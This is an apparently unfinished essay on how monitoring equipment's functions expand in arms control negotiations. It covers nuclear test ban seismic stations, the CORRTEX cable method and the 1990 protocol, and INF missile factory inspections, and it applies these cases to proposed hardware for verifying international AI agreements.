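# Requirement creep in negotiated monitoring equipment, from arms control to AI verification hardware

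## Why states bargain over what monitoring equipment can do

Arms control agreements often let each side check that the other is complying, and much of the checking depends on equipment such as seismometers that detect underground explosions, cameras at factory gates, radiation detectors and sensors on aircraft. The state or organisation that uses the equipment is the inspecting party, and the state on whose territory it operates is the inspected party. Before the equipment goes into service, the two bargain over its function list, an agreed statement of what it may measure and how finely, how long it may keep the readings, and who may see them. The list then tends to come under pressure to grow. Requirement creep is the gradual addition of functions, performance or uses beyond those in the first agreement. Researchers now propose similar equipment for agreements on artificial intelligence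 (AI), where it would monitor the use of large numbers of specialised computer chips.

The bargaining is hard because each added capability helps the inspecting party catch violations but could also let it spy on the inspected party, or sabotage it if the device can act on what it watches. Much of the worry is about collateral information, which is whatever the equipment reveals beyond what the compliance check needs. Missile telemetry, the data a missile sends back by radio during a test flight, shows how hard it is to separate collateral information from what the check needs. SIPRI's *Technology and politics*, a chapter published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute in 1985, explains that telemetry let American analysts measure a missile's throw-weight (roughly, the load it can carry), which the SALT II treaty limited, and also helped them estimate its accuracy, which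 the treaty did not limit. Soviet negotiators held that verification should gather only what a specific treaty provision required. In the mid-1970s, after learning through espionage how much American satellites could pick up, the Soviet Union began to encrypt its telemetry.

The two superpowers' treaties protected "national technical means", the satellites and antennas that a state operates from outside the other's territory, but never defined the phrase or listed the methods it covered. One American explanation, which SIPRI records, was that some methods were too sensitive to discuss and that an incomplete list would cast doubt on any method it left out. The vagueness spared both sides long negotiations and left room for new technology. It also let each side decide for itself which methods were legitimate. Equipment on the other party's territory allows much less vagueness, because the inspected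 party has to let it in.

### Enough transparency, but not too much

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) model this conflict formally in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. One state may arm in secret, and the other can attack, arm in response or offer a deal. Arming and war both waste resources, so a deal that prevents them leaves a surplus for the two states to share. Coe and Vaynman argue that states seldom make such deals because monitoring has to meet two requirements at once. It must give the monitoring state a good enough chance of noticing secret arming (the transparency requirement), and it must not give that state so much militarily useful information that attacking or out-arming the other becomes more attractive than keeping the deal (the security requirement).

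The transparency requirement comes from the choice facing a state tempted to cheat. Say that an attempt to arm costs k and succeeds within one period with probability λ, and that monitoring catches an attempt still in progress with probability τ. Success is obvious to everyone. The state complies if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here S is the largest reward for compliance that the other side could offer and later withdraw, G is what the state gains by being newly armed compared with being caught and punished, and δ is the discount on payoffs one period away. The left side is the expected loss from cheating and the right side is the expected gain. Better monitoring raises τ and therefore the left side, so no promise is credible below some minimum τ. That minimum is higher for a state that can arm quickly or whose new arms would greatly shift the balance of power.

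The security requirement sets a maximum for τ, because as τ rises, the monitoring state also learns more about the other state's bases, stocks and weaknesses, which improves its prospects in a war. Beyond some point, no division of the surplus can satisfy both the monitoring state, which could attack its exposed opponent, and the monitored state, which could shut out the inspectors and arm. If the minimum τ is higher than this maximum, no deal is possible. If monitoring revealed only compliance, the model would always allow a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat.

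Both sides in the Cold War saw early that inspection could expose their secrets. CIA analysts wrote in 1951 that the more thorough the inspection, "the greater would be the risk of sensitive disclosures by the US". In the early 1980s American officials proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of Soviet missile sites, then concluded that they could not accept the same inspections at home. Between the world wars the British Admiralty opposed inspection because it would have exposed how far British stocks of war material had run down. Coe and Vaynman argue that the naval treaties of that period succeeded because states could count each other's battleships from spies' reports and newspapers, without inspection. Their starkest case is Iraq in the 1990s. Inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that hid his weapons programmes, but the same office ran his personal security,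 and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. On captured tapes, his officials discuss whether giving in to an inspection request would endanger the regime.

These cases show that the trade-off was real and that officials argued about it in those terms, but they show less about how often it was decisive. Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 percent of all arming in the past two centuries, but that figure measures the size of the races, not the share of them the trade-off caused. Earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic politics is difficult mainly because the trade-off is severe, with each side refusing monitoring intrusive enough to satisfy the other's hawks.

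The reply is fair, but it leaves open who decides how much detection is enough. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an essay that applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to AI, discusses the test ban talks of early 1963, when Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and neither came from a seismologist. If the minimum is partly political, it can change while the equipment stays the same. Daley describes a loop in which fear of espionage makes the inspected party restrict access, restricted access leaves doubt, opponents of the agreement use the doubt to raise the standard, and the higher standard requires more intrusive monitoring. He offers no data, but his argument plausibly explains how pressure to expand a function list can arise even when every device on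 it works as promised.

A monitoring device has many functions, which the model hides by treating openness as a single quantity. Each function adds to both the chance of detection and the collateral information revealed, but in different proportions. Negotiators who consider the functions one at a time may therefore find a combination that both sides can accept, even after a broad demand for access has failed. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles followed this pattern, with a sensor meant to recognise banned missiles leaving a factory while hiding the details of permitted ones, although the X-ray scanner there later caused a dispute.

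### Two kinds of creep

The phrase "requirements creep" comes from software engineering and weapons procurement. The University of Ottawa's *requirements creep* (2001), a glossary entry for software engineering students, defines it as the growth of requirements during development until the system is more expensive and more complex than anyone intended. The entry adds that this happens when changes are really "enhancements in disguise". Capers Jones (1996), a consultant who studied thousands of software projects, put the average growth at about 1 percent a month, so almost a third of the features in a three-year project may be afterthoughts. In one three-year project he saw, the finished product exceeded the original functions by about 289 percent. Clients who change their minds cause some of this growth, but in *Strategies for managing requirements creep* (1996), Jones traced the problem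 to the fact that many programs automate activities that people only partly understand at the outset. States that sign an agreement on a fast-moving technology similarly have only a partial understanding of it when they sign.

In procurement, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, used the term in *Weapon System Requirements* (2016) for unplanned changes in a programme's requirements. Military chiefs had complained that such changes were driving up costs. An earlier GAO report, *Defense Acquisition Process* (2015), tested that complaint against all 78 major weapons programmes and found that only five had raised their key performance requirements between 2009 and 2013. Most of the growth was in more detailed requirements. The Army's Future Combat System, a plan to equip whole brigades with connected vehicles and sensors, kept the same seven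 key requirements from its start until its cancellation, but by then engineers had translated them into more than 50,000 detailed ones.

GAO did not count this as creep, since the engineers were working out what the seven requirements already implied. The same thing can happen to a monitoring device. A treaty's list of seven functions could stay unchanged for decades while the detailed specifications changed enough to describe a quite different machine.

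"Function creep" is a term from the study of surveillance and technology regulation, and it usually refers to systems already in use. An essay from the AI Now Institute gives the example of a system that controls access to company grounds and ends up tracking attendance. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, noted that hundreds of publications a year used the term although nobody had written a paper on the concept itself. He defined it as an "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore disputable change in the proper work of a data-processing system. Each step looks like a small extension of what the system already does, but at some point the system is doing a different job, and people can reasonably object that nobody agreed to it. The term is also an accusation, and an inspected party may well apply it to a change that the inspecting party considers an upgrade.

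The requirements for treaty equipment can grow in four ways, both before and after delivery. An inspecting party might install a meter at a data centre to check that the site draws no more electricity than its owner declared.

- A new function: the meter also begins to record network traffic.
- Better performance of an old function: it takes a thousand readings a second, where it used to take one a minute.
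- A new use of data already collected: analysts go back over last year's readings to work out when a company trained its models.
- Supporting features: the meter gains more storage, a modem and remote software updates.

A function list that names only what a device measures will cover the network traffic but not the other changes. Faster readings call for a performance ceiling, an agreed upper limit on how well the equipment may measure. Reusing old readings changes nothing in the device, so no hardware inspection would find it. In the case of AI, Daley argues that the monitored party has to consider what a rival may infer from stored data with future analytical systems as well as current ones. Storage and modems are perhaps the easiest additions to approve because they measure nothing, but a modem that sends readings out can also bring commands in, and a software update can introduce any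 of the other changes.

### Why one more function is more work than it looks

Coe and Vaynman suggest that states could avoid the trade-off by using a third party they both trust, which would see everything and report only whether the inspected party complied. But each state may fear that the third party is biased or that its rival has penetrated it, as the United States reportedly penetrated the United Nations inspection teams in Iraq. A device that takes sensitive measurements and releases only a narrow result is a mechanical version of that third party, and it raises the same two fears. The inspecting party therefore authenticates the equipment, checking that it is genuine and reports accurately, while the inspected party certifies it, checking that it is safe and reveals no more than agreed.

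Both checks have to cover the device's trusted base, meaning all the hardware and software that must work as stated for anyone to trust that the output is correct and the secrets are safe. If a security module, a small processor that guards cryptographic keys, only counts the operations a chip performs and signs the total, an examiner has to study the counting code, the signing code and the one port through which the total leaves. If the module also accepts remote updates, it needs code to receive a new version, code to check who signed it, memory to hold it and a port that accepts data from outside, where an attacker can try sending malformed input. The examiner also has to work out what happens when an update arrives halfway through a count, or when someone reinstalls an old version with a known flaw.

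The number of combinations grows faster than the number of functions. Ten functions make 45 pairs and, if each function can be on or off, 1,024 possible settings. An eleventh adds ten pairs and doubles the settings to 2,048. These counts overstate the examiner's work if designers keep functions physically separate, because the examiner can then study each part alone and concentrate on the boundaries. Leaving a function out is also not always safer, since a device without an update function keeps whatever flaws it shipped with.

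AI verification hardware would bring these problems into data centres. The term covers circuits and devices that let one party check how another uses its AI chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers computing that occupies thousands of these chips for months, and describes three technical approaches. Security features inside the chips could log what the chips do, network taps could intercept data passing between them, and analog sensors could record physical quantities such as power use. The inspected party would want to protect its models, training data and code. When the paper was written, many of the technologies it describes did not yet exist or had not been seriously tested.

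Some of these designs rely on attestation, in which a device signs a statement about its identity and its software or settings. In a typical scheme, the chip computes a short fingerprint of its software as it starts up. A checker sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs both the number and the fingerprint, using a secret key that never leaves the hardware. The checker verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software. The random number prevents the chip from replaying an old answer. A manufacturer could defeat the scheme by keeping a copy of the key, which would let it forge the statement, or by altering the circuit that computes the fingerprint so that the chip reports the approved software while running something else.

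Two states that distrust the maker of a monitoring device would both have to examine the hardware. The inspecting party needs to rule out a device that reports compliance whatever the chips are doing, and the inspected party needs to rule out a hidden channel that leaks its models or a command that shuts its chips down. Neither can rely on the other's examination, because that would mean taking a rival's word on the point in dispute. Both would also need to check the finished chip against the design, since the factory may have built something else. Baker and colleagues list this check, which would compare a scan of the chip with its design file, among the open research problems.

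## Seismic stations and yield measurement in nuclear test bans, 1977 to 1990

In July 1977 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a treaty to ban all nuclear tests. Much of the bargaining concerned a seismometer at the bottom of a borehole. Instruments in other countries can record the seismic waves from an underground explosion, but the waves from a small explosion are faint, and analysts can mistake them for those of a small earthquake. American and British officials therefore also wanted instruments inside the Soviet Union, at what the negotiators called National Seismic Stations.

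### What a station contained

The station had few parts. *Comprehensive Test Ban (CTB) Negotiations* (1978), a minute from the Foreign and Commonwealth Office (FCO), Britain's foreign ministry, describes a package of seismometers in a deep hole, with tamper-proof instruments at or just below the surface. A small shed would house the power supply, and ideally a dish would send the readings to a satellite. Nobody would live there, but maintenance teams would visit regularly, including Russians at British sites. *CTB Negotiations*, a draft paper by British officials from about the same time, lists only a seismometer in contact with firm rock, a means of recording or continuously transmitting its signals, and devices to guard against tampering.

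Tamper protection was the first problem. The United States needed it to verify that nobody had altered the readings, but it meant the Soviet leaders would have to accept a sealed, American-designed machine sending data from their territory. In November 1977 Paul Warnke, head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told President Carter that the Soviets still opposed automated stations but had agreed in principle to some additional national stations with provisions to assure the validity of the data (*Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*). In a later memorandum he wrote that "authenticated" stations had "important political and ideological implications" for the Soviet leadership, and he expected a long negotiation.

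The Americans were also asking for equipment they had not finished designing. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State*, the Soviet delegate Petrosyants said that his side did not want to buy a "pig-in-a-poke" and needed to see detailed designs. Johnson, for the Americans, offered drawings but not precise designs of the production model, because he expected further changes. He added that Soviet experts might have useful suggestions before the designs were final. Petrosyants's objection was reasonable, because his government would have been accepting a short list of functions for a machine whose detailed specifications could keep changing after the agreement.

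### Fifteen stations, then ten

In June 1978 an American interagency committee settled on 12 to 15 single stations, with a right to convert perhaps one or two into larger installations later, according to the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting* (1978). On 27 June the American delegation made its first proposal, for 15 stations at named locations, five of which already had seismic equipment. The treaty would last five years, and the stations would be in place within two years of its entry into force. The proposal also included an upgrade of at least two stations to arrays, clusters of about 25 instruments whose combined signals make a faint event easier to distinguish from background noise.

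The Soviets responded with a two-stage plan in which existing stations would start work with the equipment they had, and better equipment, with continuous and authenticated data, would come later. The Americans and British accepted the two stages but wanted the better equipment working everywhere within the same two years, so they gave up very little.

By October the three governments were discussing a treaty of only three years, and the Americans cut their request to ten single-borehole stations, three of them at existing sites. They put off the question of arrays until talks on a replacement treaty. On 27 November the Soviets replied that a three-year treaty needed no stations. If the others insisted, they would accept ten on the basis of "equal obligations", meaning ten in the United States and ten on British territory as well. They declined to discuss the stations' technical characteristics,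 which would depend on whether the treaty could in principle run beyond three years.

Both sides linked the equipment to the length of the treaty. British officials reasoned that the Soviet Union would have little reason to cheat during a three-year ban because it could schedule its tests before and after. A longer ban would increase both the temptation to cheat and the damage that undetected tests could do, which would strengthen the case for a denser network. The Soviets seem to have used the link the other way round, holding back on the equipment's performance until they had an answer about the treaty's length.

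### "Equal obligations"

The Soviets named ten sites for Britain. One was Eskdalemuir in Scotland, which already had a seismic station. The others were Aldabra, Brunei, Tarawa, Pitcairn, Malden, Port Stanley, Egmont, Belize and Hong Kong, several of which were no longer British. The FCO official C. L. G. Mallaby wrote in a draft telegram to governors overseas, *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (1979), that there was "no convincing verification case" for ten stations in the dependent territories. That April, Mallaby (1979) told colleagues that the Soviets had made clear that the requirement was "purely political" and that they were prepared to be flexible about locations.

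British officials weighed several replies in an FCO (1979) options paper. One was to offer fewer than ten stations and ask the Americans to reduce their own demand to match. The officials thought six stations in the Soviet Union would be technically acceptable for three years, provided that everyone agreed at signature that the network could be enlarged if the ban lasted longer. But they saw that a smaller network might hurt the treaty's chances in the US Senate, and they expected the Soviets to still want equal numbers.

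Britain could also accept an obligation for ten stations and leave some of the sites undecided, but the Soviets would probably ask for the same delay in choosing sites on their own territory. Or it could simply offer ten. The FCO paper describes nine possible overseas sites as "harmless, although unnecessary on technical grounds". Some were so noisy that stations there would improve Soviet detection only of tests within a few tens of kilometres. Britain could frankly call the ten stations the "political price" of good ones in the Soviet Union. But if it accepted equality now and the Americans later asked for a better Soviet network, the Soviets might demand better stations on British territory too. Reciprocity discourages requirement creep in this way, much as it had when American officials thought about "anytime anywhere" inspections at home, but it also discourages additions that are technically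 justified.

A covering note, *Comprehensive Test Ban* (1979), asked ministers how to answer the Soviets and which department would pay. Another FCO minute, *Comprehensive Test Ban Negotiations* (1979), reports a decision to accept two stations on dependent territories, and perhaps more if it proved essential. By April, however, London had approved only one station. Cyrus Vance, the American Secretary of State, wrote of a "deadlock". The Soviets had agreed to ten stations, which he called "the most intrusive verification arrangement in any arms control agreement to date", and he wanted Britain to move more than halfway towards their position. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on that spring, the American ambassador held Vance's message back because a British election was days away. Margaret Thatcher won the election, and Britain still accepted only one station.

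Meanwhile, before anyone had built a station, American officials had found a different purpose for the same British equipment. Stations in the Southern Hemisphere, including the Falkland Islands, could help to watch Argentina and South Africa, neither of which was party to the talks. Stations there would do nothing to check British compliance, which was their official purpose, and British experts thought the Americans might be exaggerating what the instruments could detect, according to another FCO (1979) minute. Even so, in 1980 Vance favoured asking Congress for money for the equipment if Britain would accept three stations in its southern territories.

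### Who may see inside the equipment

The negotiators made some technical progress in late 1979, once the Soviets agreed to limited discussions before the British number was settled. In December the American ambassador reported that the Soviets had accepted US specifications for the seismic part of most of the borehole package. *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* (York, 1979) lists three points that remained open: linearity (whether the output stays proportional to the ground motion), noise level, and the recovery of the data "with fidelity". The Soviets still refused to negotiate treaty text on the stations until Britain changed its position.

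That autumn the negotiators also settled a disagreement over inspectors' equipment. The Soviets had wanted to leave its details, and the inspectors' rights and functions, to consultations before each on-site inspection. The Americans wanted the fundamental rights and functions in the agreement itself, and the Soviets gave way. Case-by-case approval would have protected the inspected party from an over-broad list, but it would also have let that party delay any inspection by arguing about the tools. (The comprehensive treaty that states signed in 1996 has its own provisions for a list of inspection equipment.)

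The next dispute began in Washington. The Soviets could not judge a station without examining it, and by the spring of 1980, after the invasion of Afghanistan, American officials were worried about what they would learn. A working group searched the prototype for parts that raised technology-transfer concerns. It was then to assess less advanced substitutes, including how much they would degrade the station's performance and delay the programme. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on that spring, a White House committee would decide whether to withdraw an offer to lend the Soviets a prototype for joint testing. National Security Council staff advised against closing the deal over British stations at that time, writing that the British "would probably be amazed" if Washington tried, given Thatcher's personal opposition to a test ban.

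One station had seemed close to installation. In 1979 the United States proposed an instrument at Obninsk, a Russian city, without waiting for agreement on the wider network, and the Soviets accepted a few months later. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the United States had by then decided that its technology controls would not allow it to supply the equipment. Gregory van der Vink worked for a consortium of university seismologists, and Christopher Paine for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. The United States had asked for a machine too advanced to show to the Soviets, who would have to approve it. Cruder parts would have been easier to share but somewhat worse at detection.

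### Estimating an explosion's size from a distance

The Reagan administration opposed a complete ban and returned to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had ratified it, though both said they were observing it. The limit had little to do with monitoring. The director of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and the Defense Secretary then insisted on 150. Van der Vink and Paine judge that seismic stations outside the testing country could easily have monitored any of these limits.

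Stations around the world had no trouble noticing a 150-kiloton explosion. The difficult part was measuring its energy, or yield. Seismologists first worked out a magnitude from the height of the recorded waves, and then converted it into a yield with a formula of this kind:

m = a + b log q + c

Here m is the magnitude, q is the yield in kilotons, a and b come from past explosions of known yield, and c corrects for the rock beneath the test site. Hot rock under Nevada weakens seismic waves, so an explosion of the same yield at the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, has a larger magnitude when measured from abroad. Americans had known of the problem since the mid-1960s, when they set off an 80-kiloton device in Alaska and the formula based on Nevada put its yield at 300 kilotons.

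When the two sides began to observe the 150-kiloton limit in 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring centre reported Soviet tests well above it. In 1977 a scientific panel agreed that the estimates needed a correction, but it recommended one only about half as large as the seismic data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating a Soviet test. That caution is defensible in a military warning system, but it made legal tests near the limit look like violations. Van der Vink and Paine write that, as a result, the executive branch repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations from 1981 to 1990. With the best estimate of the correction, a few tests still came out above the limit, but all were within the scatter expected if every test had been legal.

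Their charge of misrepresentation concerns the remaining error, which officials described as a "factor of two". The phrase meant that if an explosion had a true yield of 150 kilotons, 95 percent of measurements would fall between 75 and 300, and more than half between 118 and 190. In 1987 Robert Barker, who led the American negotiators, told senators that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might "with 95 percent probability" have had a yield as high as 300. He presented the range as if its far end were likely. Van der Vink and Paine put the chance of a 300-kiloton test measuring 150 or less at under one in 40. A government planning to cheat could not choose the direction of the error, and the same test was just as likely to measure above 600.

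Smaller violations were easier to hide than this example suggests. On the same assumptions, a 200-kiloton test would have had roughly one chance in five of measuring at or below 150 kilotons. If the errors were independent, three such tests would all have looked legal about one time in a hundred. An error in the correction for the rock would not have been independent, because it shifts every measurement from a site in the same direction. Officials' technical worry about that correction was therefore reasonable, and the remedy was to calibrate the site with explosions of known yield.

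More measurements could reduce the random part of the error. If Z independent methods each have an uncertainty factor K, the combined factor is

F = K^(1/√Z)

so two methods with a factor of 2 give about 1.6, and three give about 1.5. Besides the fast waves that travel through the body of the Earth, seismologists can use waves that run along its surface and others trapped in the upper crust. Stations inside the Soviet Union would have made this easier, since some of these waves are hard to record from far away. Policymakers continued to hear "factor of two".

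The treaty's original protocol required the parties to exchange yields and other data for two tests from each geologically distinct area when the treaty was ratified, so that they could calibrate their measurements. Some senators hesitated to ratify because they doubted the measurements, and the data that would have improved them did not arrive until June 1988.

### A cable beside the bomb

President Reagan responded by renegotiating verification around an on-site method called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave from the explosion crushes and shortens the cable. The engineers measure its remaining length electrically over a few thousandths of a second to track how fast the shock wave expands. A larger explosion drives the wave outwards faster, so a formula based on earlier American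 tests can convert the speed into a yield, given the properties of the surrounding rock.

Supporters of the cable method had a serious case. In August 1986 the administration predicted that it would have an uncertainty factor of 1.3 at Soviet sites, so that a 150-kiloton test would usually measure between about 115 and 195 kilotons. Officials called the cable a "direct" measurement and complained that seismologists were extrapolating to Soviet geology from tests in very different places. They also argued that an occasional illegal test of 300 to 450 kilotons could have military value, because most Soviet long-range missile warheads now had yields in the 500-kiloton range. The cable also gave the inspecting party its own figure, an advantage that van der Vink and Paine pass over rather quickly. An exchange of declared yields can calibrate a test site only if each side believes the other's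 declarations.

The prediction rested on four experiments in Nevada and applied only to explosions above 50 kilotons in kinds of rock where the Americans had already tested. Officials often left out the restriction on rock type in public. The method was no more direct than seismic measurement, since both infer the yield from the motion of the ground. It also requires a precise measurement of the distance between bomb and cable. The size of the shocked region grows roughly with the cube root of the yield, so an error of one metre in ten in the distance produces an error of about a third in the yield, or 50 kilotons near the limit. The result also depends on which time window of data analysts use. For a 62-kiloton American test in granite, one window gave yields from 45 to 175 kilotons with an average of 110, and a narrower window gave an average of 60. Analysts knew which window to use from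 earlier tests in similar rock.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, concluded that the cable would not be significantly more accurate than well-calibrated seismology. Van der Vink and Paine rely heavily on this study. Both were involved in the issue, as van der Vink had directed the study and Paine's organisation had set up seismic stations around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The study's advisory panel did include weapons laboratory scientists and a former director of the CIA, though it did not formally endorse the conclusions. As later support, van der Vink and Paine plot four Soviet explosions recorded in Norway against yields published in a Soviet journal. All four fall within a factor of 1.3, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

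In 1988 the two governments tried the cable together in the Joint Verification Experiment, with one test at each country's site. Several dozen Soviet scientists went to Nevada, where the cable reportedly measured the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. American officials said the test was clearly below the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations, a kind of instrument that American specialists dismissed as unreliable, had measured 140 kilotons. The cable had performed within its stated accuracy, but any method will sometimes show a false violation when a country tests right up to a limit.

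### The 1990 protocol

The two governments signed a new protocol in June 1990 that kept both methods. For a test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, the inspecting party could use the cable, seismic stations, or both. For a test planned above 35 kilotons, it could instead inspect the site and take rock samples, unless the planned yield was above 50 kilotons and it used the cable. In each of the first five years, it could also use the cable on two smaller tests if the other side planned fewer than two large ones. The stated purposes of this provision were to build confidence and to improve the inspecting party's "national technical means", which included seismic stations abroad. The negotiators had thus openly given the cable a second purpose, to calibrate seismic measurements.

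Under the seismic option, up to five inspectors could go to each of three existing stations in the inspected party's territory. The cable option allowed up to 35 at the test site, or 45 for an unusual test, and they placed their sensors about 11 metres from a nuclear weapon. The cable option also restricted the inspected party's own experiment. In a standard test, the canister holding the explosive could be no more than 12 metres long, and inspectors could measure its outside, watch workers lower it into a vertical hole, and collect rock samples.

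A cable that close to the explosion picks up electrical signals as well as the crushing of its own length. The protocol let inspectors use one of these signals, the electromagnetic pulse, for timing, but others might have revealed something about the weapon. Each cable therefore had to pass through an "anti-intrusiveness device", which cut off any signal unrelated to the yield measurement but was not allowed to block the data that the inspectors needed. The inspected party supplied the device from types that both sides had approved, and that party alone controlled the trigger once everyone had left the area before the test.

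For all other equipment, the protocol's equipment section required the inspecting party to hand over a set before the first use, with a full inventory, operating instructions and electrical diagrams. The inspected party then had 45 days to approve it or to name unacceptable characteristics in writing. It could object on grounds of intrusiveness, containment of the explosion, safety or security. The inspecting party could modify the equipment and submit it again. Equipment for every later test had to have the same components and technical specifications as the approved set. The inspected party could have anything that differed removed and stored under both sides' seals.

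For the main cable equipment, the inspecting party had to bring two identical sets in sealed containers. The inspected party chose one for use, added its own seals, and examined the other for up to 30 days with no inspectors present. With the sensing cables, it first mixed the items from both sets at random to make two new sets. The procedure addressed both sides' concerns fairly well. If the inspecting party hid a listening device in one set, there was an even chance of that set being examined. If it hid a device in both, the examined set was certain to contain one, though the examiners still had to recognise it. The inspectors could check from their seals that nobody had opened the set they were about to use. The protocol allowed them to bring only one set of seismic equipment, but they then lost that assurance, because the inspected party could examine the instruments that would take the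 measurements.

The inspected party could also keep some of the equipment and data. It could cut up to 150 metres of cable from the set it examined and, after the test, up to another 150 metres from the cables that carried data above ground. It could keep the gas-blocking devices the inspectors had cut from the examined set for pressure tests. It chose one of two identical copies of the cable data, and the inspectors could keep the other copy "but no other such data". After a test it had another 30 days alone with the equipment, and the protocol did not count erasing the memories before returning the equipment as damage.

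Unless the protocol said otherwise, inspectors could not have cameras, sound recorders, telescopic devices, personal computers or their own radios at the site, and they could not take away soil, plants, water or animals. The inspected party's staff took photographs at the inspectors' request. If the inspectors brought a satellite telephone, the inspected party could limit its frequencies with filters, disable manual tuning and monitor every transmission. The function list for seismic equipment specified sensors covering 0.1 to 10 hertz, which was a technical standard and perhaps also a limit on performance.

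If the inspectors wanted to depart from the approved block diagram, which shows how the equipment fits together, they had to give notice at least two days before the final rehearsal. The change stood unless the inspected party rejected it in writing, with reasons, within one day. After a rejection, the inspectors went back to the last approved arrangement, so a dispute over an upgrade could not by itself stop a measurement.

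Larger changes went to a consultative commission of the two parties, which could agree to modify verification procedures without formally amending the treaty, including to reflect improvements in existing technologies. The protocol mentions new technologies separately, and the commission was only to "consider" them. This seems to distinguish a better version of an agreed device from a different kind of device, but the protocol includes no test for telling them apart.

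American inspectors never used these rules at a Soviet test. The Soviet Union carried out its last test on 24 October 1990, seven weeks before the treaty took effect, and the inspection rights covered only tests held at least 200 days after its entry into force. The equipment section is an unusually complete model of how two distrustful states can share a measuring instrument, but there is little record of how it worked under pressure.

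### When a requirement blocks agreement

The CORRTEX cable needs a hole beside the bomb and months of preparation, so it could verify a limit on large explosions but not a complete ban, which requires catching secret tests. Van der Vink and Paine think this was much of its appeal. They quote Frank Gaffney, a Pentagon official who had just left the administration. He wrote in 1988 that some in government regarded CORRTEX's limitations as "virtues", because time spent on methods irrelevant to a complete ban made it easier to stave off demands for one. White House officials privately told *Scientific American* much the same. Because these admissions come from people close to the policy, they are good evidence that some officials wanted delay, but weaker evidence about the senators and analysts who doubted the seismic estimates for technical reasons.

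The administration's treatment of seismic data is harder to defend, because someone who sincerely doubts a method would normally want it tested. In 1987 members of Congress proposed 12 American stations in the Soviet Union, and the Soviets seemed willing to accept them. The White House rejected the idea while criticising seismologists for having no hard data from Soviet sites. In 1988 the administration told a House committee that comparing such stations with the cable would serve "no practical purpose", and complained in the same set of answers that there was too little data to support the accuracy claimed for seismology.

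Opposition to a ban predated the argument over measurement. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing, Proliferation, Weapons* (1980) records that in March 1977 the chiefs advised that a complete ban was not in the country's interest, citing its possible effect on military capabilities. Van der Vink and Paine see a conflict of interest, since the institutions that judged whether a ban was verifiable also opposed it. Opponents will always find a technical objection, because no network detects explosions of every size. An American interagency group accepted in the *Paper Prepared by the Special Coordination Committee Working Group on Nuclear Testing* that the United States could verify a complete ban only above certain yields. It added that the Soviets would not know exactly where those limits lay, which might deter cheating. The Office of Technology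 Assessment explained that calling a treaty verifiable or unverifiable requires deciding how much risk is acceptable.

Technically sound requirements, as well as exaggerated ones, can obstruct negotiations. Britain's position that one station was enough was probably correct as seismology, and it helped to hold up the talks for a year. The Soviet demand for ten had no technical basis, but the Soviet government had accepted ten stations on its own land. Motives on both sides are hard to recover, and the technical merit of a requirement is a poor guide to them.

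A government's response when the other side accepts its requirement is more revealing. The United States withdrew from Obninsk after the Soviets had accepted it, although the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan could explain the withdrawal without bad faith. It also helps to ask whether a requirement has a stated end. Under the British idea of six stations, more would be permitted if the ban lasted beyond three years. When the Bush administration sent the threshold treaty to the Senate in 1990, the cable method was agreed and the protocol was complete. The administration declared that a period of implementation must come before any further limits on testing, but it did not say how long that period would last.

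## Missile factory inspections, 1987 to 1991

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It also let each side keep up to 30 inspectors at the gate of a plant on the other's territory. This monitoring began in the summer of 1988, while the test ban negotiators were still arguing about cables. The Americans lived outside the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant, a missile factory in the Urals, and watched it from there, while the Soviets watched a rocket motor plant at Magna, Utah.

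The Votkinsk plant had made the SS-20, a two-stage missile that the treaty banned, and was now making the SS-25, a three-stage intercontinental missile that the treaty permitted. The two looked much alike from outside, according to *A Status Report on INF Inspections*, from the National Academies Press. Each missile left the plant in a canister inside a railcar. An inspector could measure the canister with a tape measure but could not tell which missile was in it. The treaty let inspectors have canisters opened, but only a limited number of times each calendar year.

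For the other missiles, the Americans planned to use an X-ray machine called CargoScan, which would measure the length and diameter of the second stage through the walls of the railcar and canister. The US government regarded the machine as critical, according to a history of the US On-Site Inspection Agency hosted online by the Federation of American Scientists. The Soviets used much less equipment. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported in June of that year that the Americans had 28 television cameras at Votkinsk and the Soviets had four at Magna. The Americans measured vehicles with an infrared scanner connected to a computer, while the Soviets used a long pole with black and white stripes.

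### What CargoScan could show

The two governments took two years to settle the details. On 21 December 1989 they signed the *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, which listed equipment for both factories, often by manufacturer and model, and set rules for using it.

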